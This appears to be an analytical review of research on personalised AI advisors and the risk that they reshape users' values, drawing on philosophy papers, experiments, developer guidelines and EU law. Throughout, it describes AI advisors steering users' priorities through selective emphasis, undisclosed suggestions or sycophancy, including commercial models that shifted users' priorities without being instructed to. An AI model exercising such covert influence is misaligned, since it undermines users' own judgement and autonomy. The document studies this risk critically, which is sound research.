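In *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025), Queloz objects that co-reasoning ignores power. Queloz draws on Judith Shklar's "liberalism of fear", which puts preventing the worst evils, such as domination, before achieving the greatest good. For Queloz, the worst evil here would be someone using personalised advisors to manipulate people unable to resist.

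Queloz points out that when a user and her AI advisor disagree about what she really values, the advisor can always reply that "you felt differently on these 132 prior occasions". She can't match its memory or analysis, so she may find it hard to resist the advisor even when it is wrong.

Lang (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, agrees that she would find the advisor's evidence hard to resist, and thinks she should, because strong evidence should be hard to dismiss wherever it comes from. She ought to take it seriously if 30 friends and relatives gave her as much evidence, or if she found the same pattern in her own diary.

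The comparison is weaker than it looks, because thirty friends have seen Anna in different settings and may disagree, while the 132 occasions all come from one record that one system compiled and interpreted. Even if the record is flawless, it is mainly good evidence that Anna used to value vegetarianism, and so that the model wasn't faulty. She would have the same history whether she had now changed her mind or was making excuses, so the record does little to show which is true.

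Queloz also fears that companies or governments could control the advisor. Lang replies that once a personalised advisor is paired with a user, it should take in data only from her. Outsiders could then influence it only through the basic commitments it can't do without, such as its logic and its theory of value change. Lang concedes that it would be hard to verify whether a company had followed this design. Lang also understates how much outsiders decide before the pairing, since developers train the underlying model and write its standing instructions. Rahman and colleagues found that three commercial models moved people's priorities in the same direction, though no one had instructed the models to do so.

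Queloz's last worry is that personalised advice turns political problems into matters of self-improvement. Suppose Ruth, the user with the job offer, works on Sundays because her employer refuses to hire enough staff. An advisor built around her aspirations might help her manage her time better when her real problem is the staffing. Lang answers that this depends on the user. Someone who aspires to inner detachment may treat oppression as a psychological obstacle, while someone with political aims could use co-reasoning to pursue them. This answer works for people who already have political aims, but it doesn't help Ruth if she has never thought of working on Sundays as a political issue.

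Queloz proposes three political constraints on personalised advisors. Lang accepts the first, accepts the second with reservations, and resists the third:

| Queloz's constraint | Lang's answer |
|---|---|
| Preventing domination takes priority | Agrees that it should come before helping users fulfil their aspirations |
| The public can contest the norms by which advisors operate | Agrees, but has doubts about how much "democratic control" Queloz wants |
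| Advisors recognize civic burdens that no one can personalise away | An advisor that pushed such beliefs or aspirations on its user would no longer be personalised |

On the third constraint, Lang is right that an advisor can't serve a user's own values while pressing Queloz's politics on her. But the advisor could tell Ruth what the law says about working hours, or that her colleagues have the same complaint, without telling her what to aspire to. She could then decide whether her problem was personal.

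### Limits on an advisor's influence

Co-reasoning tests whether a change is real, but not whether the advisor caused it. Anna might reject vegetarianism calmly, sincerely and with good reasons because her advisor had spent weeks praising local dishes and never mentioned animals. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, address this gap. They treat a user's preferences and beliefs as things that an AI changes as it acts, much as it changes the outside world, and they judge how those preferences develop over a whole period. The AI tries to improve the user's well-being, which it can only estimate, within five limits:

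| Limit | What it requires | What it could mean for Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values stays below a set level | The advisor doesn't stoke her appetite and her guilt at once |
| Reflective endorsement | At the end of the period, she wouldn't much prefer that things had gone differently | She is content with how her diet changed |
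| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline | The advisor doesn't move her far from the path she would otherwise have taken |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences don't grow, on average | It doesn't exaggerate the health risks of a meatless diet |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the advisor is about what she wants, the more it protects her future options | It advises her not to cancel her vegetarian cookery course tonight |

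Lang doesn't say what the advisor could do while the evidence remains unclear, but the last limit suggests an answer. It matters even more for Ruth, whose advisor could suggest asking the employer for another week before she gives up her flat.

Bounded influence is the limit most relevant to the Anchoring Problem. At each step, Kanwal and Tran compare the user's expected preferences with the advisor and under the baseline. They cap both the gap at any one step and the sum of the gaps. In an invented example, Anna's advisor drops anchor, and she rates the importance of vegetarianism from 0 to 10 each week:

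| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Sum of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the advisor | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | |
| Baseline: no advisor | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| Baseline: advice from a vegetarian friend | 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 |

Anna's ratings stay the same while she uses the advisor, but it has still influenced her considerably, because without it she would have lost interest in vegetarianism. An advisor that keeps a user to her old values can therefore reach its limit on influence as fast as one that talks her out of them. If the caps are 2 for any week and 4 in total, the advisor exceeds both when its influence is measured against having no advisor, but neither when it is measured against having a vegetarian friend instead.

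The verdict thus depends on the baseline, and Kanwal and Tran don't settle on one. They suggest that a human tutor may be the right comparison in education, and admit that "no intervention" is a poor one for someone already heading toward addiction or violence. Developers can estimate any baseline only for groups of users, not for Anna individually.

Two of the other limits share weaknesses with simpler proposals. Anna could achieve inner coherence by giving up her ideal, and at the end she would endorse the change based on whatever values the advisor had left her with. Kanwal and Tran don't claim to have found the correct set of limits, and they leave open how to measure most of the quantities involved. A developer could combine their proposal with Lang's, using co-reasoning to examine what Anna says about a change and a cap on influence to catch changes that she explains sincerely but that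 came from the advisor.

### No trial of co-reasoning so far

There appears to be no published trial of co-reasoning. Lang reports none, and Kanwal and Tran offer a mathematical sketch but no experiment. It is therefore unknown whether an advisor can tell a real change in values from an excuse, or whether users would tolerate its questions.

The closest evidence concerns the second question. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 people in the US and UK a values questionnaire and eight everyday dilemmas. Each dilemma involved two competing values. The researchers used the questionnaire to see which one a participant ranked higher, and treated the option that fit that value as the one she favoured. Three AI advisors then replied. The first supported that option and argued from her higher-ranked value. The second supported the same option but argued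 from the other value. The third argued for the opposite option, but from her higher-ranked value. For example, the third might tell a parent who puts family first to take a promotion because the extra money is a way of caring for the children.

When asked whom they would consult, participants chose the third advisor in 40% of cases and each of the others in about 30%. This preference weakened when they imagined using the advisors for new tasks. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12% for consultation to 38% for letting an advisor act on their behalf.

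This is mildly encouraging for co-reasoning because it suggests people will listen to an advisor that disagrees with them by appealing to their own values. But Park and colleagues inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have preferred the opposite option all along and picked the advisor that agreed with them. The advisors also never told a participant that she was wrong about her own values, which would probably be much harder to accept.

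A trial could recruit people with a stated aspiration, such as eating less meat, and randomly assign them an advisor that keeps to the original goal, one that follows every change, or one that reasons through changes with them. Researchers could plant errors in some of the user profiles to see which advisors corrected them. They couldn't plant a real change of values or a moment of weakness in the same way, so they would have to ask participants months later whether they had meant what they said, and check the answers against what they had been eating.

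## Socratic assistants and developers' rules for giving advice

A Socratic assistant mainly asks questions and tests reasons, and leaves the conclusion to the user. Unlike an advisor that co-reasons with the user, it doesn't need its own picture of what the user values.

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, Lara and Deckers (2019) proposed the Socratic assistant as an alternative to two other designs. In one, a machine makes people's moral decisions for them. In the other, users enter their values and the machine works out what follows, much as a personalised advisor does. They object that this second design leaves users passive, because users can accept or reject each recommendation without understanding how it follows from their values, and nothing prompts them to question those values. If the machine stopped working, users might decide no better than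 before they had it.

The user of the Socratic assistant proposes an answer, the assistant questions it, and the user decides, so the user has "the first and the final word". The assistant's questions follow six criteria. The examples for Ruth are invented.

| Criterion | What the assistant checks | A question for Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical support | Whether the facts behind a judgement are true | How do you know your partner couldn't find work there? |
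| Conceptual clarity | Whether the key words have a clear meaning | What do you mean by "selfish"? |
| Logic | Whether the conclusion follows and fits her other judgements | You think he shouldn't decide alone. Why may you? |
| Ethical plausibility | How her view compares with ethical theories and common opinion | Do you know that most people would disagree? |
| Personal limitations | Whether tiredness, hunger or noise may impair her thinking | You slept four hours. Should you decide tonight? |
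| Execution | How to carry out the decision | If you accept, when will you tell him? |

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, develops the design under the name SocrAI and adds a seventh criterion, understanding how the other people affected think and feel. Lara believes the assistant can stay neutral because its criteria concern how people reason, not what they should value. To protect that neutrality, it should have no human or animal appearance and should not imitate the user's emotions. Users should also be able to interrupt it and ask where its information comes from.

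One objection is that an assistant without values of its own could only make people better at arguing. Lara replies that many moral positions fail if they have to be consistent, precise and factually sound, but accepts that several incompatible positions would pass. In 2021 Lara thought slow and clumsy dialogue might limit the assistant, but current chatbots have largely removed that obstacle.

### Who chooses the questions

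Lang objects that something must decide which questions the assistant asks. Suppose Ruth gives one reason for taking the job and one for staying, and the assistant asks "Is that really your best reason?" four times about her reason for staying and once about her reason for taking the job. Each question is fair, but she will find more weaknesses in the case for staying. The chatbot in Teng and colleagues' experiment did much of its steering this way.

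The objection also applies to the criteria, two of which are less neutral than they look. As part of the logic criterion, Lara and Deckers want the assistant to ask for an overall principle when a user's judgements rest on different ones. Philosophers such as Queloz, who think values don't form a tidy system, would reject this request. A user who complied might give up something she cares about only to make her answers fit together. The plausibility criterion includes asking users whether they know that a value is uncommon, which only people with unusual values have to answer. Such reminders can change people's values, as Maio and colleagues' invented peer rankings did.

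Lara would also let the assistant learn its own teaching strategies. For example, it might learn to ignore a user's inaccuracy and follow the argument to the end, if that made the user more precise. Good teachers do this too, and a user who had agreed to it would probably not mind, but one who hadn't been told would be influenced without noticing.

The choice of questions matters more because people trust machines. Lara and Deckers expect users to find the assistant more persuasive than a human partner in dialogue, and consider this an advantage. But participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments kept following an assistant that was always wrong, so such trust would make both good and badly chosen questions more persuasive.

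Lang's objection is therefore right that a Socratic assistant isn't neutral, but it doesn't show that such an assistant is as directive as one that recommends an answer. Designers can publish the questions, ask the same ones about every option, and reverse their order for half the users to see whether the order changes users' conclusions. Lang's co-reasoning advisor needs the same precautions because it also chooses what to ask.

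### Koralus on inquiry in place of nudges

Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, proposes which questions an AI agent should ask. The paper starts by criticizing nudges, which are changes in how options are presented that affect people's choices without removing any option. For example, an employer nudges its staff by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out.

Koralus fears that AI agents could nudge people in every area of life, and each person differently. People can argue in public about a warning label on a bottle because they all see the same one, but private nudges give them no shared experience to argue about. Koralus thinks a general notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be as useless as a cookie banner. The paper also cites a reanalysis that found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for publication bias, so the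 fear is justified only if AI nudges are stronger than the familiar ones.

The alternative is an agent that helps people reach what Koralus calls erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "to do with questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if the person would keep it after considering an appropriate range of further questions. In one example, a hungry customer in a hurry would order fish and vegetables, which he would also choose after long reflection. Then the delivery app asks whether he has seen today's most popular dish. He worries about missing out and orders something he wouldn't have chosen on reflection. The app only asked a question, so asking questions isn't enough to protect people's judgement unless the questions help them reach a view they would keep.

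Koralus would let communities of people who seek the truth about a subject decide the appropriate range, and calls their shared set of questions an "inquiry complex". Koralus's model is a good philosophy tutor, whose opinions influence which questions come up. Students can still answer those questions differently, and they have not failed if they end up disagreeing with the tutor. Users would choose which communities' questions their agent draws on.

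This partly answers Lang's objection. Career coaches and couples' counsellors would ask Ruth different questions. If she chose the coaches because she already leaned towards the job, she could reach a judgement that survived all their questions but not the counsellors'.

Koralus's idea suggests a useful test, though. After a dialogue, researchers could ask users randomly selected questions written by people who disagree about such decisions, and count how many users change their minds. If the assistant helped, fewer should change their minds than among people who thought alone. Stubborn users would also stick to their choice, so researchers would have to check that users could state the case against it.

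### The deliberation.io experiments

The largest experiments on Socratic dialogue with AI concern politics. They used deliberation.io, an open-source platform for public debate that Pei, Enríquez and colleagues (2025), in *DELIBERATION.IO*, describe. *Beyond argumentation*, a Stanford working paper, reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants in total. The first asked whether people with mental illnesses should be allowed to buy guns. The public registration, Braley (2025), in *Evaluating the impact of AI-powered reasoning in deliberative processes*, describes the tasks:

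| Task | What participants did | What the comparison helps rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Socratic dialogue | Answered an AI's open questions about their argument; the AI gave no opinion | |
| Reflective paragraph | Wrote four or five sentences supporting their view, without AI | Thinking about the issue alone |
| Emotion regulation | Discussed their feelings about the issue with an AI | Any conversation with an AI on the topic |
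| Grammar correction | Had an AI correct only their language | Using an AI and writing more clearly |
| Waiting | Waited two minutes for a page to load | The passage of time |

People with extreme positions on guns and mental illness moderated them more after the Socratic dialogue than after the reflective paragraph, the emotional conversation or the grammar correction. The comparison with the reflective paragraph matters most, because neither Rahman and colleagues nor Teng and colleagues had a group write about the question alone.

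The second experiment covered abortion, handgun regulation and voter identity checks. Participants with extreme positions again became more moderate, most of all on abortion. They also donated more across party lines and endorsed fewer extreme comments. *Beyond argumentation* doesn't mention any discussed issue on which moderation failed. However, the effect hardly spread to issues that participants hadn't discussed, and only part of it remained a month later.

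This experiment compared the dialogue only with grammar correction, so it can't rule out that a few minutes of solitary writing would have had the same effect when the topic was abortion. The researchers registered the study on February 26, 2025, but listed February 6 as the start of the intervention, so they seem to have made their plan public after collecting the first data.

### Whether moderation protects judgement

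The researchers wanted people to move from an extreme stance towards the middle, which Braley lists as a primary outcome, labelled compromise. The AI had no instructions to favour either side, but a method that reliably draws people towards the middle steers them whether or not anyone intends it to.

A shift towards the middle doesn't by itself show whether a dialogue protected people's judgement, because very different methods produce it. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) tested a chatbot instructed to move people to the midpoint. In the first of two experiments, it reduced polarization by 20 percentage points, and the effects lasted a month. In *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026), chatbots argued against the most polarized views of 1,035 participants, whose positions also became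 less extreme.

Some of the movement may come from the scale itself. Suppose 90 people start at +5 on a scale from −5 to +5. A dialogue makes 30 of them more convinced, leaves 30 unchanged and moves 30 down by two points. The first 30 can't go above +5, so the average falls by (30 × 2) ÷ 90 = 0.67 points, even though equal numbers became more and less convinced. A control group wouldn't correct for this if its task didn't change anyone's views. The scale also affects people who start at 0, because they can only move outwards.

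In another experiment, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025), in *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, surveyed 2,243 people about tariffs and about legal status for undocumented immigrants. In some groups, an AI asked participants up to three follow-up questions about their reasons and was told not to lead them. People who first chose an answer and then explained it to the AI gave more polarized answers when they saw the same questions again later in the survey, perhaps because they had used the interview to defend their first answer. Part of the difference from the Stanford results may come from where people started, since those results concern people who began at the extremes, while Austin and colleagues measured changes in everyone's answers. The paper is a preliminary draft, but it gives good reason not to assume that open questions make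 people more moderate.

Two findings suggest that the Socratic dialogue respected participants' judgement. Participants felt as much in control as people in the other groups, and the transcripts showed them considering more alternative perspectives. Their sense of control is weak evidence, since people in many experiments have failed to notice an AI's influence. Their attention to other perspectives is better evidence, because considering the other side is part of judging well whatever one concludes. But views moderated mainly among people who had little confidence in their view at the start and were susceptible to cues from political elites. These people might have moved just as readily if the AI had pushed them the other way.

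Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* proposes a standard that doesn't treat the middle as correct. An AI's influence on users' views should resemble that of a deliberative poll, in which randomly chosen citizens who disagree hold structured discussions and answer the same survey before and after. It would then be acceptable for an AI to moderate users' views on issues where such discussions also moderate people. This is an improvement, because extreme views are sometimes right. An American in 1850 who moved halfway towards the defenders of slavery would not have reasoned well. However, the standard can't help Ruth much, because no deliberative poll will be held on whether she should move.

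The experiments therefore give fairly good evidence that questions can make people consider other views. Whether that improved their conclusions remains unknown.

### Written rules for disagreeing with a user

A purely Socratic assistant never has to tell a user that it disagrees, but commercial chatbots often have to decide whether to do so, and their developers write rules for such cases.

*Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes text that developers could adopt. Under this draft, an advisor may hold views about what is good for the user and for society, but must not push the user towards a decision. If it raises something the user didn't ask about, it says that this is a separate point. If it disagrees, it states its view and reason once and then helps with the request, unless doing so would cause serious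 harm.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, limits how Claude may influence people. Claude may change people's minds with evidence and sound arguments, and may appeal to their emotions only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. According to the constitution, something has probably gone wrong if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. Anthropic also asks Claude to be wary of promoting its own views and to encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude.

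*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) describes a version of OpenAI's Model Spec built on five values, including human agency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Models should serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets, and a person's instructions are usually the clearest signal of what that person values. A model that disagrees with a user therefore starts from the user's wishes rather than its own view of what would be best.

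Suppose Ruth has said for weeks that her partner comes first. One evening she asks her advisor to write an email accepting the job, and adds that she will tell him at the weekend. The advisor thinks he should hear before her employer does. Here is how it might apply each set of rules:

| Rules | What the advisor might do | What the rules leave unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's draft | Write the email, mention as a separate point that she may want to talk to him first, and ask whether she has to reply tonight | Whether to stay silent if she seems likely to find this preachy |
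| Anthropic's constitution | Write the email and remind her accurately of what she said about him, or ask how she thinks he will react, without playing on her guilt | How firmly to press a view it should be wary of promoting |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Write the email, since that is her instruction, and point out that it seems to conflict with what she has told it she values | Whether tonight's instruction outweighs weeks of earlier statements |

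All three allow nearly the same reply, and Ruth can send the email in each case. The uncertainty in the last row is a practical example of Lang's Anchoring Problem.

The differences matter more if Ruth doesn't want to hear about her partner. Forethought tells the advisor to hold back when it expects the user to find a point preachy or irrelevant, and to consider whether she would thank it for the challenge, now or in hindsight. The aim is reasonable, since people stop using an advisor that lectures them. But the advisor would then say the least about the other side to users who most want to avoid it, which comes close to the sycophancy the same draft forbids.

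The draft's example of a career decision shows how hard it is to avoid pushing the user. A product manager feels an "itch" to do something else and asks for options. Forethought wants the advisor to mention work with a positive impact, in case the idea appeals to him. The sample answer lists four possible causes of the itch, including a wish for more meaningful or impactful work. The imaginary user then says he wants "something more meaningful", and the conversation turns to mission-driven organisations. He may have wanted this all along, or he may have picked up a suggestion that the advisor had an undisclosed reason to include. Readers can't tell which from the transcript, and the rule about flagging separate considerations doesn't clearly apply, because the point answered his question.

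Selective emphasis of this kind is the hardest thing for such rules to control. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec named it as one way a model might steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. But a model can follow that rule sincerely and still write four paragraphs about salary and half a sentence about a partner, because it has no agenda that it could identify.

Developers could test whether rules like these reduce an advisor's influence on values by comparing how otherwise identical models with and without the rules affect users, but no such trial seems to exist. Forethought compared its preferred answers with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and found that the models' replies often went straight into detailed analysis without addressing whether the user was approaching the decision in the right way. The exercise was exploratory, lasted a few days and used a handful of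 scenarios, and it assessed the replies rather than their effects on users.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, but only if several conditions hold together:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
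- It leads them to take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate provision covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The ban has applied since February 2, 2025. Since August 2, 2025, companies that break it have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

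The text is ambiguous about whether manipulation must be intentional. The word "purposefully" suggests that someone must mean to manipulate, while the reference to a technique's effect suggests that results can be enough. According to guidelines the European Commission issued in February 2025, the ban may cover a system that learned manipulative techniques in training, even if its provider didn't intend it.

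Even on this broader reading, the shift that Rahman and colleagues found would probably fall outside the ban. The conversations contained no identifiable manipulative technique, the shift was brief, and none of the participants' own decisions depended on it. If a similar shift led Ruth to accept a job she would otherwise have refused, it might meet the condition about decisions, but she couldn't prove what she would have done without the advisor. It would also be hard to call a well-paid job in another city a significant harm. Some lawyers propose judging providers by the foreseeable effects of their systems, which would solve the problem of intention but not the other problems.

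### What each safeguard addresses

The designs and rules in this section rely on five safeguards, each aimed at a different failure:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Questions first | The user hands over the judgement | Tested on political issues with mixed results: extreme views moderated on deliberation.io, but Austin and colleagues found more polarization |
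| Disclosure | The user doesn't know that the advisor favours one side | Tested, and weak: a biased writing assistant moved attitudes even when people knew about the bias |
| Open disagreement | The advisor confirms whatever the user already thinks | Partly tested: critical replies made people readier to repair a quarrel than flattering ones did, and Hruschka and Appel reduced polarization with counterarguments |
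| Outside views | One advisor's bias goes unchallenged | Tested for showing people others' opinions, which changes their own; apparently untested as a check on an AI advisor |
| User-set limits | Influence builds up beyond what the user wanted | No published trial found |

Disclosure and open disagreement still help by giving users a chance to object. But people may still be influenced by attempts at persuasion that they have recognized, as Velez and colleagues found with an openly persuasive chatbot.

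Outside views can also steer a user. Pei and colleagues describe a feature of deliberation.io that shows participants how everyone else answered. In a randomized experiment on using the military against peaceful protesters, seeing this display increased agreement across party lines that such protest should be protected, and made people more willing to sign a petition or contact their representatives. Other people's real opinions are relevant, but an advisor that tells Ruth what most people would do should name its source, because an invented majority can sway her just as much. A second chatbot may share the first one's bias, as Rahman and colleagues' three models seemed to. A friend who knows both Ruth and her partner is more likely to notice what the advisor has left out.

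Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) offers practical ideas for user-set limits. One is a Socratic coach that agrees with the user beforehand on the kind of support she wants, and that could specialise in decisions such as taking a new job in another city. Another is a "guardian angel" that watches for decisions she may regret and escalates from a small visual cue to gentle questions to an explicit warning.

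These limits control how often and how forcefully the system intervenes, but not how far Ruth's priorities move, which she can't easily observe herself. An advisor could ask her to rate her values before she starts using it and again every month, and show her any large change next to her original answers. Changes with good causes would trigger the same alert as changes the advisor produced, so she would still have to work out what caused each one, preferably with someone other than the advisor.
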